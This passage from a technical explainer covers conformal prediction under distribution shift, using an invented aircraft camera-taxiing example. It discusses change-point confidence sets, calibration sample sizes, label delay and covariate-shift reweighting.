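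The estimated change point comes without a margin of error. If the last few dry runs happened to be bad, the capital would start to rise before the rain, and the estimate would be too early. Grava and Vrins also acknowledge that their scores are not exchangeable, because the model changes at every step, so the usual limit on false alarms does not apply. They suggest using a fixed calibration set to avoid this problem.

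*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) presents an algorithm that chooses how much recent data to use without looking for a change point. To estimate a current average, such as a model's error, the algorithm compares each window of recent data with all the shorter windows inside it. A difference too large to be noise suggests that the longer window contains outdated data. The algorithm then picks a window that balances the bias from outdated data against the noise of a small sample. This also works when conditions drift gradually, but the chosen window may still contain some data from the old conditions, even if the estimate of the average is nearly optimal.

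A few outdated runs matter less in the training set than in the calibration set. In the training set they may make the model worse, but a sound calibration set will then produce a larger bound. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) applies this difference in an algorithm that divides time into rounds. The algorithm trains on all data from before the current round, including data from before earlier shifts, but calibrates only on the previous round, which it treats as free of change.

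### A confidence set for the change point

For calibration, the operator needs to know how wrong an estimated change point could be. Saha and Ramdas (2025) construct a confidence set, which is a range of candidate times that contains the true change point with a stated probability. To use it, the operator must specify in advance which distributions could occur before a change and which could occur after it, and no distribution can be in both groups. Their 2026 paper on distribution-free localization removes this requirement.

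Number the runs in the log from 1 to τ, the run at which the alarm goes off, and let T be the first wet run. To find out which runs are safely wet, the operator needs an upper limit on T. The method tests every candidate t from 2 to τ as follows:

1. Suppose that t is the first wet run. Runs 1 to t − 1 are then all dry and exchangeable.
2. Go backwards from run t − 1. At each run j, compute q, the share of runs from j to t − 1 with a smaller score than run j, with a random rule for ties. If the supposition is correct, q behaves like the monitor's p when nothing has changed.
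3. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it at each run by 1 + λ(q − 0.5). The number λ is between −1 and 1, and the program chooses it from the results of earlier bets. With λ = −1, this is the familiar function 1.5 − q.
4. Note the largest capital reached on the way back to run 1, and call it M_t.
5. Keep t as a possible change point if

M_t ≤ 1/(β r_t)

where β is the tolerated probability of error, and r_t is the probability that the monitor would still be running at t if nothing had changed.

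The remaining candidates form the upper confidence set. The operator can treat every run after the set's largest element as wet, with confidence 1 − β. Saha and Ramdas name recalibration as one use for these data.

Suppose a candidate t is ten runs too late. The backward walk passes ten wet runs and then reaches the dry ones. If the first dry run has a smaller error than all ten wet runs, q is at most 1/11, and the function 1.5 − q multiplies the capital by at least 1.4. Later gains are smaller, because each dry run is also ranked against the dry runs already passed, but a dozen or so dry runs can bring the capital to 20, enough to reject t at β = 0.05 when r_t is close to 1. A candidate only two runs too late usually stays in the set, because two wet runs hardly affect the ranking of hundreds of dry ones. The set therefore tends to extend a little beyond the true change point, and the operator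 loses a few wet runs.

Candidates that are too early usually remain as well, because all the runs before them are dry. To exclude them, Saha and Ramdas construct a lower confidence set by betting forwards from each candidate to the alarm. The runs before the smallest candidate in this set can safely be treated as dry. Combining the two sets gives limits on both sides, with a total error probability of at most the sum of their individual error probabilities.

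### Correcting for the alarm

The factor r_t corrects for the operator looking for a change point only after an alarm. By Ville's inequality, the test rejects the true change point T with probability at most β r_T. Before T, the data are distributed as if no change were coming, so the monitor reaches T without an alarm with probability r_T. Given that it does, the probability of a wrong rejection is at most β r_T / r_T = β. For example, if r_t is 0.8 and β is 0.05, the threshold rises from 20 to 25.

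If the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator can use 0.99 for r_t. For a CUSUM monitor based on ranks, the operator can estimate r_t by running the monitor many times on random numbers and calculating the fraction of runs that are still going at t. This works because, without a change, such a monitor behaves the same way for every distribution of scores. Other monitors require a separate historical sample from the old conditions. One method reruns the monitor on reshuffled copies of this sample, but it sets r_t to zero for any t beyond the sample's length. The threshold is then infinite, so the operator cannot exclude any of those later candidates.

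Methods for a log of fixed length don't need this correction. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, test each candidate by shuffling the data before it and the data after it separately. If the candidate is the true change point, every shuffle is as probable as the original order. They keep the candidate unless the original order fits a change at that point much worse than most of the shuffles do. This could suit an engineer who reviews a completed month of data known to contain one change. When an alarm decides where the log ends, the shuffles are no longer equally probable, since many would have set off the alarm earlier or not at all.

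### Why the confidence depends on a true alarm

The stated confidence applies only if the alarm is true, meaning that the change happened no later than the alarm:

P(T is in the set | τ ≥ T) ≥ 1 − β

After a false alarm, the change is still in the future or will never come, so no set of past runs can contain it.

Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove that an unconditional guarantee is impossible for any monitor with a finite average run length. If the true change is far enough in the future, such a monitor will almost certainly raise a false alarm first, and a set drawn from the runs so far will miss the change. Guaranteeing that the set contains the change point with 95% probability, wherever that point lies, would require a monitor with at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm.

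Monitors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can meet this condition. If that chance is at most 1% and β is 5%, the set contains the true change point with probability at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, without conditioning on the alarm.

After a false alarm, all the runs in the log come from the same conditions as the next one, so no outdated runs can contaminate the calibration set. The remaining danger is that the runs selected for recalibration may be an unusual streak.

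### How precise the sets are

Saha and Ramdas tested their two-sided sets on simulated normal data whose mean jumped by two standard deviations at observation 500. With a CUSUM threshold of 50,000, the alarm came on average about 43 observations after the change. Sets with a 90% target contained the true change point in 92% of true alarms, and they averaged 8.6 elements when the alarm was not unusually early. This suggests the operator could have kept about 30 of the post-change observations that restarting at the alarm would discard. When the jump was only one standard deviation, the average delay rose to 67 observations and the average set size to 26 elements.

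The sets stayed at about nine elements even when the change came as late as observation 4,500, if the threshold rose in proportion, to 450,000. With a threshold of 90,000, the alarm came about 12 observations sooner, but the sets averaged 131 elements. According to the theory, this growth comes from candidates before the change. Under conditions that exclude extremely late alarms, the part of the upper set after the change has a bounded average size. An operator who only wants to identify new data can therefore do well even when the two-sided set is wide.

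In an image experiment, a stream of handwritten 3s switched to 7s at observation 400, and the 90% set ran from 395 to 400. In a harder version, the mixture changed from 80% 3s to 80% 7s, and the set ran from 396 to 407, so all images after 407 counted as new.

Saha and Ramdas also used the wine data, with red wines replacing white from observation 400. They computed only the lower set, which a winery could use to decide which bottles it could still sell as white. The set's smallest element was 387, so the first 386 wines were white with 90% confidence. The set extended to 499 because a lower set isn't designed to exclude late candidates. It therefore doesn't help choose red wines for recalibration.

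These experiments all had one abrupt change. If the rain grows steadily heavier, there is no single change point to find, and even the latest runs may soon be out of date.

### Whether the recalibrated guarantee is exact

Suppose that rain begins at run 300, the alarm comes at run 340, and the largest element of the upper set is 309. The operator can treat the 31 runs from 310 to 340 as wet. The theorems of Saha and Ramdas concern the position of the change point and do not show that a bound calibrated on these runs has exactly 95% coverage. In general it doesn't, because the scores of these runs helped determine both the alarm and the starting point, while the next run affected neither, so the 32 runs are not exchangeable.

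*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in multi-stage decisions, where the bound from one stage determines which cases remain for calibrating the next. In one example with 40 cases, each of two stages should keep half of the cases that reach it, so a new case should pass both with probability at least 25%. The actual probability is 10/41, or 24.4%, because the case that set the first bound always remains in the second sample, and a new case never has that role. If the scoring rule is fixed, such errors can go in either direction and shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases. If the scoring rule is refitted to the reused cases, the guarantee can lose up to one rank for each of them.

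The same worst-case allowance would protect the aircraft operator, but it removes the benefit of reusing earlier runs. Suppose the new calibration set has 30 runs from before the alarm and 169 from after it. To guarantee 95% coverage whatever the 30 earlier scores are, the operator has to use the 192nd smallest score instead of the 190th. At least 162 of the 192 smallest scores belong to runs after the alarm, so this bound can't be smaller than the 162nd smallest of those 169 scores. But that score already guarantees 95% coverage without the earlier runs, since 162/170 is just over 0.95.

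Splitting the data avoids this problem. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one part of the data to choose a setting and another to estimate its risk, which restores exact validity after the choice. In the taxiing example, the operator could use only odd-numbered runs for the monitor and the confidence set, and keep the even-numbered runs for calibration. If the runs are independent, the even-numbered scores do not influence the alarm or the starting point. Hore and Ramdas similarly interlace their data, learning a scoring rule on one half and locating the change with the other.

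The confidence set can still miss the change point, so the total allowed error has to be divided between that error and miscoverage. After a true alarm, the starting point chosen using the odd-numbered runs falls in the rain with probability at least 1 − β. If it does, the even-numbered runs from that point on give coverage of at least 1 − α. With α and β both at 2.5%, overall coverage is at least 0.975 × 0.975, or just over 95%, provided that the rain stays the same.

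The disadvantage is that the monitor takes about twice as long to collect the same evidence, because it receives only every other run. This lengthens the risky period before the alarm. To avoid this delay, an operator can give the monitor every run, retrain the camera's network on the wet runs from before the alarm, and calibrate only on runs recorded afterwards.

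## How much fresh calibration data is needed, and how long does it take to collect?

If an operator calibrates only on runs recorded after the alarm, the calibration set starts empty, and the suspension lasts until there are enough runs to support the new guarantee. The minimum number depends on the desired coverage and on how much risk of an unlucky calibration set the operator can accept.

### The smallest usable calibration set

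The bound is the k-th smallest of n scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If k is larger than n, there is no such score, and the bound has to be infinite. A finite bound therefore requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The minimum is 19 runs for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. At each minimum, k equals n, so the bound is the largest score in the set. With 19 runs, the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest score of all 20.

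The resulting 95% is an average over all possible sets of 19 runs. To find how far a single set can fall below it, replace each score by the share of all wet runs with a smaller score. This share is the coverage that a bound at that score would have. If the runs are independent and ties are impossible, the shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the errors look like. The training-conditional coverage is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, and its distribution is

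Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

which has mean k/(n + 1). *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk, but statisticians have used the same mathematics since Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance limits in the 1940s. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects the two.

When the bound is the largest of n calibration scores, its coverage is below c only if all n scores are below the c-quantile of the score distribution, which has probability cⁿ. With 19 wet runs, true coverage has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of being below 90% and a 38% chance of being below 95%.

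An operator who wants 95% confidence of at least 95% coverage needs n calibration points such that 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59. This number is well known in nuclear engineering. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) discusses the "0.95/0.95" rule for judging whether a reactor meets its safety limits. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 among the sample sizes for estimating contamination.

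Suppose that one aircraft at the invented airport carries a reference instrument, and that it makes six labelled runs on a wet day. The minimums then take this long to collect:

| Coverage | Runs for an average guarantee | Wet days | Runs for 95% confidence | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 59 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 17 | 299 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 167 | 2,995 | 500 |

Holding back even-numbered runs from before the alarm, as described earlier, may not shorten the wait. Suppose this leaves 16 usable wet runs. That method uses an α of 2.5%, which raises the minimum to 39 runs. The operator still needs 23 more, four more than if they started afresh.

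### What a larger set buys

A bound set at the largest of 59 scores is usually wider than necessary, because its average coverage is 59/60, or 98.3%. The bound also depends on the particular sample drawn. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 further samples of 59 and compared the maximum of each with that of an initial sample. The new maximum was larger in 234 of them. For any two new samples, the chance that the second has the larger maximum is one half.

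In the taxiing example, one unlucky run could push the bound above the 1.0 m that the controller tolerates. With more runs, the operator can ignore the worst few and keep the same confidence. Using the second largest of 93 scores as the bound gives 95% confidence of at least 95% coverage, as does using the fifth largest of 181.

In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) recommend fixing a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then using the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank that meets both. In their example with 100 cases and a 90% target, about 46% of ordinary conformal bounds covered less than 90%, and about 10% covered less than 86%. The original 199 dry runs also had about a 46% chance of covering less than the promised 95%. To be 95% confident of reaching that coverage, the operator would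 have had to use the 195th smallest score instead of the 190th.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable advice before deployment, but at six runs a day, collecting that many would mean 167 wet days of suspension.

### From the last run to a new guarantee

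Collecting runs is only part of the suspension. Its length is roughly

n/r + d + c + v

where n is the number of runs needed, r the number of labelled runs per day, d the wait for the last label, c the computing time and v any extra time for checks.

The 59 runs take ten wet days. If technicians take two days to turn the instrument's recordings into true positions, the last label arrives on day 12. Labeling adds only two days in total because the aircraft keeps recording while the technicians work. Sorting the 59 scores takes no noticeable time. Retraining the camera's network could take much longer, and it needs separate runs.

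The operator then checks the bound on the 12 runs from days 11 and 12, whose labels arrive by day 14. A check this small can expose a large mistake, such as positions recorded in feet instead of metres, but it cannot confirm the coverage. A bound with 95% coverage has a 46% chance of at least one miss in 12 runs, and a bound with 85% coverage has a 14% chance of no misses.

The suspension lasts 14 days if every day is wet, but if it rains on one day in three, collecting the runs alone takes about a month. Longer suspensions also increase the downtime from false alarms. In the earlier example, two-day suspensions made automatic taxiing unavailable 9% of the time. With 14-day suspensions, it would be unavailable 41% of the time.

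Label delay does more harm to methods that adjust the bound after every case. One of these is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. After a miss, it lowers its working value of α, which widens later bounds, and after a success it raises α slightly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes the case where each outcome arrives τ steps late. The procedure then splits into τ interleaved sequences, each corrected only once every τ steps, so the worst-case gap between the long-run miss rate and its target grows in proportion to τ. Over 7,000 forecasts with a 10% target miss rate and a step size of 0.016, the paper's formula gives a worst-case gap of 0.8 percentage points for a delay of one step and 33 points for a delay of 40.

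Other work on delays reaches similar results. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of up to n rounds by running n copies of its algorithm in turn, so each copy learns from only one round in n. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), constants in the guarantee grow in proportion to the longest delay.

A delay also matters less when conditions last longer. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, the correlation falls to 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. For the aircraft, labels that take two days to arrive are useful in a wet month but too late for an afternoon shower.

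### Why more images do not shorten the wait

A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 in a one-minute run, so two runs would supply 1,200, apparently enough for 99.9% coverage. But suppose water smears the lens in one wet run out of five and spoils every image in that run. Two wet runs would then have a 64% chance of including no smears, in which case their 1,200 images would contain no examples of the main danger. Fifty-nine wet runs would almost certainly include some with smears.

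*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) presents a conformal method that can use all the repeated measurements but gives every group the same total weight, however many measurements it contains. If each run is a group, the method still needs 19 runs for 95% coverage. The extra images provide other information, such as how much the error varies within a run.

Using a single score per run is also necessary for the safety argument. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) proves that one score per trajectory gives a prediction band that contains an entire new trajectory with the chosen probability. A bound calibrated on individual images could hold for 95% of images and still fail at least once in most runs.

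Even whole runs may not be independent. Six runs on the same afternoon share the same shower, wind direction and puddles. For the guarantee to cover future showers, the operator has to sample different showers, and sampling 19 showers could take a whole season. Runs from a single shower can support a narrower guarantee for as long as that shower continues unchanged.

### Data collected in fallback mode

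During the suspension, the aircraft can still run the camera's network in the background, recording position estimates while the GPS backup steers. This takes little effort and adds no risk, but the backup keeps the aircraft close to the centreline at walking pace. In normal operation, the aircraft goes faster, and a camera error can steer it away from the centreline, where the views are less familiar and the network's errors may be larger.

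Suppose the camera's error exceeds a proposed bound in 2% of runs that stay near the centreline and in 20% of runs that stray from it. If 5% of runs stray in fallback mode, the bound holds in 97.1% of all fallback runs. If 30% stray when the camera steers, it holds in 92.6%. Collecting more fallback runs would not reduce this gap, because it would only make the 97.1% estimate more precise.

The difference can be much larger. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple constructed system whose state x is safe as long as it is not negative. The engineers' model predicts that a positive command increases x, but it actually decreases x. During calibration, the command is always slightly negative, so x grows and every run is safe. The engineers use these runs to calculate a 90% coverage bound on the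 model's error, and design a new controller with a safety margin of that size. To keep x away from zero, the controller gives positive commands, which push x below zero in every run. The model's error also exceeds the bound every time, so coverage falls from 90% to zero.

Real systems are unlikely to fail so completely, but the same problem occurs whenever data come from a different controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes it for robots moving among agents that react to them. A new error bound changes how the robot behaves, which changes how the other agents behave, so the recorded interactions are no longer representative. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) considers a milder case, in which the new controller changes only how often the system visits each state. Reweighting can sometimes correct this kind of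 change, called covariate shift.

Operators can make background runs more representative by having the backup drive the aircraft at normal taxi speed and weave from side to side, within limits that GPS can keep. A supervised trial, in which the aircraft steers by camera on a closed taxiway while a pilot stands ready to brake, is more representative still. The pilot keeps the aircraft safe while the guarantee is suspended. However, a closed taxiway has no traffic, so the trial may still differ from ordinary service.

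If the pilot brakes halfway through a run, nobody knows how large the error would have become. Dropping such runs would remove the cases that matter, so the operator should count their scores as infinite. A single intervention then makes the largest of 59 scores infinite. The second largest of 93 scores stays finite after one intervention, and the third largest of 124 stays finite after two. The operator has to choose among these plans before the trial starts.

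Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change controllers in rounds. In each round they collect new runs under the current controller, calculate a bound, and add an allowance for how much the scores could change under the next controller. This keeps the guarantee valid from round to round if the engineers know how sensitive the system is to a change of controller. But for 95% confidence of at least 95% coverage, their sample-size formula requires at least 600 new runs per round. The exact Beta calculation would reduce this to 59, which would still take ten wet days to collect.

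### Checking after every run

All the sample sizes so far assume that the operator decides in advance how many runs to collect. Suppose the operator instead collects 59 runs, finds one error above 1.0 m, discards the set and tries again. If true coverage at 1.0 m is just below 95%, each set has almost a 5% chance of passing by luck. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

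Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, describe a method that allows a check after every run. It bets against the hypothesis that a proposed bound is unsafe, much as a monitor bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. To test a bound of 1.0 m, the program starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(0.05 − R)

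where R is 1 if the error exceeded 1.0 m and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true miss rate is at least 5%, the game is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can accept the bound as soon as it does.

With the largest permitted bet, λ = 1/0.95, the capital reaches 20 after 59 runs without a miss, the same number as before, but a single miss would wipe it out. With λ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes 122 runs without a miss, but a miss sets progress back by only about 26 runs. Being able to survive misses and stop at any time therefore means a longer wait when no misses occur.

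### Choosing which runs to label

The method of Xu and colleagues can also reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the airport films all 500 daily runs during supervised trials, but technicians can work out the true positions for only a few. The program selects each run for labelling with probability q, which can depend on the images. It replaces R by R/q if the run is labelled and by 0 if it is not. A miss in a labelled run that had a 10% chance of being selected therefore counts ten times, which keeps the average correct.

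Labelling runs at random gains little. If every run is labelled with probability q = 0.1, the largest permitted bet is much smaller, and the capital reaches 20 only after 598 runs without a miss. About 60 of these would have labels, which is no saving over the original 59. The operator saves labels by concentrating them on the runs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Xu and colleagues show that, under a fixed labelling budget, the best q is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss given the input. Using the model's own prediction of the loss reduces the noise further, and a poor prediction slows the test without making it invalid.

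Tests in a simulation and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allowed labels for 30% of cases. For the same number of labels, targeted labelling came closer to the best safe setting than labelling every case or a random 30%. The share of trials with an unsafe setting stayed below the permitted 5%.

The method assumes that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. Collecting 598 runs at 500 filmed runs a day takes more than a day, so the rain would have to stay the same for that long. If only six runs are filmed a day, runs are scarcer than labels, so a labelling budget would lengthen the suspension.

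### Adding simulated or related data

Simulators can produce a thousand rainy runs overnight, but the simulated rain may be unrealistic. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) combines a few real scores with many synthetic ones. To limit the damage from bad synthetic data, the method computes a bound from the synthetic scores but keeps it within a range set by the real scores.

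One of the paper's experiments used 15 real images, 1,000 synthetic ones and a 95% coverage target. With these numbers, the formula sets the bound at the largest real score or the 952nd smallest synthetic score, whichever is larger. The largest of 15 real scores gives average coverage of 15/16, or 93.75%, so poor synthetic data cannot reduce average coverage below that. With the real scores alone, a 95% bound would be infinite.

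In this experiment, using only the real images gave prediction sets that included every possible label, and treating synthetic images as real led to undercoverage for some kinds of image. The combined method stayed within its theoretical limits and gave informative sets. Bashari and colleagues also used older real data in place of synthetic data. With 15 recent cases per age group from a medical-spending survey and 1,000 from the previous panel, coverage was close to the 90% target.

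For the aircraft, 15 wet runs take three days instead of the four needed for 19, but the average guarantee falls from 95% to 93.75% unless the simulated errors resemble the real ones. If the simulated scores are too small to affect the bound, there is still a chance of 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, that an unlucky set of runs gives coverage below 90%. The same would happen with the smaller dry scores.

### Updating old errors

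Another way to speed up recovery is to recalculate old errors with a model that has learned from the new data. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) define recovery time as the number of steps coverage takes to return to its target after a shift. They attribute slow recovery partly to outdated scores. The usual online methods keep updating the model, but each score in the calibration set still measures the error the model made when it predicted that point. After a shift, large errors from before the model improved can keep the bound too wide.

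Their method, RetroAdj, refits the model whenever a new outcome arrives and recalculates every score in a window of recent cases. To avoid judging the model on data it has just learned from, the score for each case is the error of a model fitted without that case. This would normally require a separate fit for every case in the window. For some models, however, a formula gives the same error from a single fit:

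(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

where Yᵢ is the true outcome, f(Xᵢ) the prediction of the model fitted to all cases, and Sᵢᵢ the weight of the case's own outcome in that prediction. With a window of 250 cases, an update took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for refitting the model separately each time.

Jun and Ohn tested RetroAdj on simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps. In a linear example with a 90% target, RetroAdj had 90.5% coverage and an average interval width of 2.89. The same type of model without retrospective adjustment had 95.5% coverage and a width of 4.13, so the adjustment made the intervals 30% narrower. In a nonlinear example, it made them 19% narrower. On electricity prices, crime rates and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 financial crisis, coverage stayed almost constant with RetroAdj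 but dropped sharply with the other methods. These comparisons of coverage over time use 250-step averages, which can hide a short dip right after a change.

The fast formula works only for certain linear smoothers, which are models that predict a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. One example is kernel ridge regression, which gives more weight to outcomes with similar inputs. The aircraft's neural network is not a linear smoother. An operator could leave the network unchanged and fit a kernel ridge model to correct its estimates, but would have to test whether the correction removes enough of the error.

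RetroAdj also gives a weaker guarantee than a new calibration set does, because it covers the average miss rate over a long period, not the probability that the next run stays within the bound. The operator could use RetroAdj to improve the camera's estimates during the suspension, but would still need fresh, independent runs to restore the original kind of guarantee.

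## Can old calibration data be reused by reweighting them?

Labelled runs are slow to collect, but every run in the new conditions produces images, even if it is never labelled. If the change affected only how often each kind of input occurs, those images may be enough to build a new guarantee from the old calibration data.

Suppose that 180 of the 199 dry runs in the invented example took place in daylight and 19 at dusk. Of the nine runs with errors above 0.8 m, six were at dusk, so the bound held in 177 of 180 daylight runs but only 13 of 19 dusk runs. If a new timetable moves 80% of taxiing to dusk and those rates persist, the bound's coverage falls from 95% to about 74%. The old records still show how the camera performs at dusk, but dusk runs make up too small a share of them.

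### Weighting the old scores

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the proportion by weighting each old score. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is the density of the input x under the new conditions divided by its density under the old. Dusk runs make up 9.5% of the records and 80% of the new operations, so each gets a weight of 0.80/0.095, or about 8.4. Each daylight run gets 0.20/0.905, or about 0.22.

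For a new run with input x, the bound is the smallest recorded score s that satisfies

Σ w(xᵢ) over old runs with Sᵢ ≤ s ≥ (1 − α) × [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

where Sᵢ is the score of old run i. The last term on the right is the new run's own weight. Nobody knows the new score yet, so the method places this weight at infinity, where it never helps to reach the required total. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives the usual k-th smallest score. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the operator needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor.

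The 199 old weights add up to 199, and a new dusk run raises the total to 207.4. With α = 0.05, runs above the bound can have a combined weight of at most 10.4. The new run takes up 8.4 of this, which leaves 2.0. Each old dusk run weighs more than that, so the bound must be at least as large as the largest of the 19 dusk scores. The operator would have obtained the same minimum from the dusk runs alone. The bound also depends on the light during the new run, because a new daylight run uses only 0.22 of the allowed weight, so one old dusk run can lie above its bound.

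With α = 0.04, a new dusk run has no finite bound because its own weight is 8.4/207.4, or 4.04% of the total. The 19 dusk runs are too few for 96% coverage, which requires at least 24 runs even in an ordinary calibration set.

### Why the weighted bound works

If someone mixes the new run with the 199 old ones and forgets which is which, then under exchangeability each of the 200 runs is equally likely to be the new one. The ordinary guarantee relies on this fact. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, a run's probability of being the new one is its weight divided by the total weight. After the timetable change, a particular dusk run is therefore about 38 times as likely to be the new one as a particular daylight run.

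The new score is therefore a random draw from the 200 scores with these probabilities, and it has at least a 1 − α chance of being at or below their weighted (1 − α)-quantile. Moving the new run's score to infinity never lowers this quantile, so the bound still holds. The proof assumes that the old and new runs are independent, that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, and that every kind of new input was possible under the old conditions. It requires no labels from the new conditions.

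*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) points out that density-ratio weights restore average coverage over the new mixture of inputs but don't guarantee similar coverage for each kind of input. If the weighted bounds covered every daylight run, coverage at dusk could be as low as 93.75% and the average would still be 95%.

### How much data the weights leave

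Reweighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the example this is 199²/1,343, or about 29. The 180 daylight runs add little because they resemble only a fifth of the new operations.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. They predicted the noise level from five properties, such as air speed, and resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Weighting by the true density ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split. Ordinary conformal prediction without a shift varied almost as much when its calibration set was only as large as the weighted set's effective sample size.

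The rule can still mislead, because it ignores the scores. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the large-sample distribution of training-conditional coverage. Its variance is approximately

E[w × (H − (1 − α))²] / n

where H is 1 if a run stays within the bound and 0 if it does not, and the average is over the new conditions. Misses on heavily weighted inputs contribute most. In the taxiing example with a 95% target, the standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points if all the misses occur at dusk and 1.2 points if they all occur in daylight. The effective sample size is 29 in both cases.

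Pournaderi also proves that the error shrinks at the usual rate, with the square root of n, only if the average weight under the new conditions is finite. The largest possible weight does not matter. When the average is infinite, the error can shrink much more slowly. In one case the theory covers, it shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

### Estimating the density ratio

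For daylight and dusk, estimating the ratio only takes counting. For richer inputs, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If p(x) is its estimated probability that x is new, the weight is

w(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x))

With equal numbers of old and new images, an image with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 4. In the airfoil experiment, weights estimated this way gave average coverage of 91.0%, whether the classifier was a logistic regression or a random forest. But in about 2% of cases the random forest assigned an input a 100% probability of being new, which made the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

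An error in the ratio can reduce coverage. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) describes the standard limit on this loss, which is the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one that the estimated weights represent. If the operator assumes 80% dusk runs when the true share is 90%, the distance is 0.1, so coverage could fall by at most 10 points. The loss in this simple case is much smaller, because even if every miss occurs at dusk, the miss rate rises only in proportion to the share of dusk runs, from 5% to 5.6%.

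Images are much harder to weight. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio for whole trajectories of a control system. It converts each trajectory into p numbers and measures its distance to the k-th nearest trajectory in the old data and in the new data. The weight is the ratio of the old distance to the new one, raised to the power p. With p = 32, a 10% error in that ratio changes the weight by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21. The paper keeps the weights within fixed limits and uses the effective sample size to measure how concentrated they are.

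The operator may be able to avoid this problem by computing the weights from a simpler quantity. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if a change affects the inputs only through one low-dimensional variable, the density ratio of that variable is enough. The aircraft operator could use light meter readings instead of pixels. This works if images taken at a given light level look the same as before and the camera's errors on them have not changed.

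### Limiting extreme weights

A few very large weights can dominate the bound, and capping them makes it more stable. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, build the cap B into the estimation of the ratio instead of trimming the weights afterwards. The cap biases the result, because it leaves some new inputs underrepresented. The lost share is

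Δ = E[max(w(x) − B, 0)] = 1 − E[min(w(x), B)]

with both averages over the old conditions. The operator can estimate Δ from the fitted weights and raise the coverage target to compensate.

Clipping helps when the extreme weights belong to a small part of the new operations. Suppose a rare kind of glare occurs in one old run in 10,000 and in 1% of new runs, so its weight is 100. A cap of 10 loses 0.9% of the new distribution, and raising the target from 95% to 95.9% makes up for it. After the change of timetable, however, capping the dusk weight at 4 would lose 42% of the new distribution, and even a target of 100% could not compensate.

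Wang and Goel prove that their method gives coverage close to the target for most calibration sets, and that the required sample size depends on the cap, not on how extreme the true ratio is. However, they assume that the family of functions they fit contains the true ratio or a good approximation of it. According to *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), there is still no check of when estimated weights can be trusted, and a classifier with more accurate weights on average can produce a worse estimate of miscoverage, because the estimate depends on the weights of the cases the model got wrong.

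### Changes that input weights cannot correct

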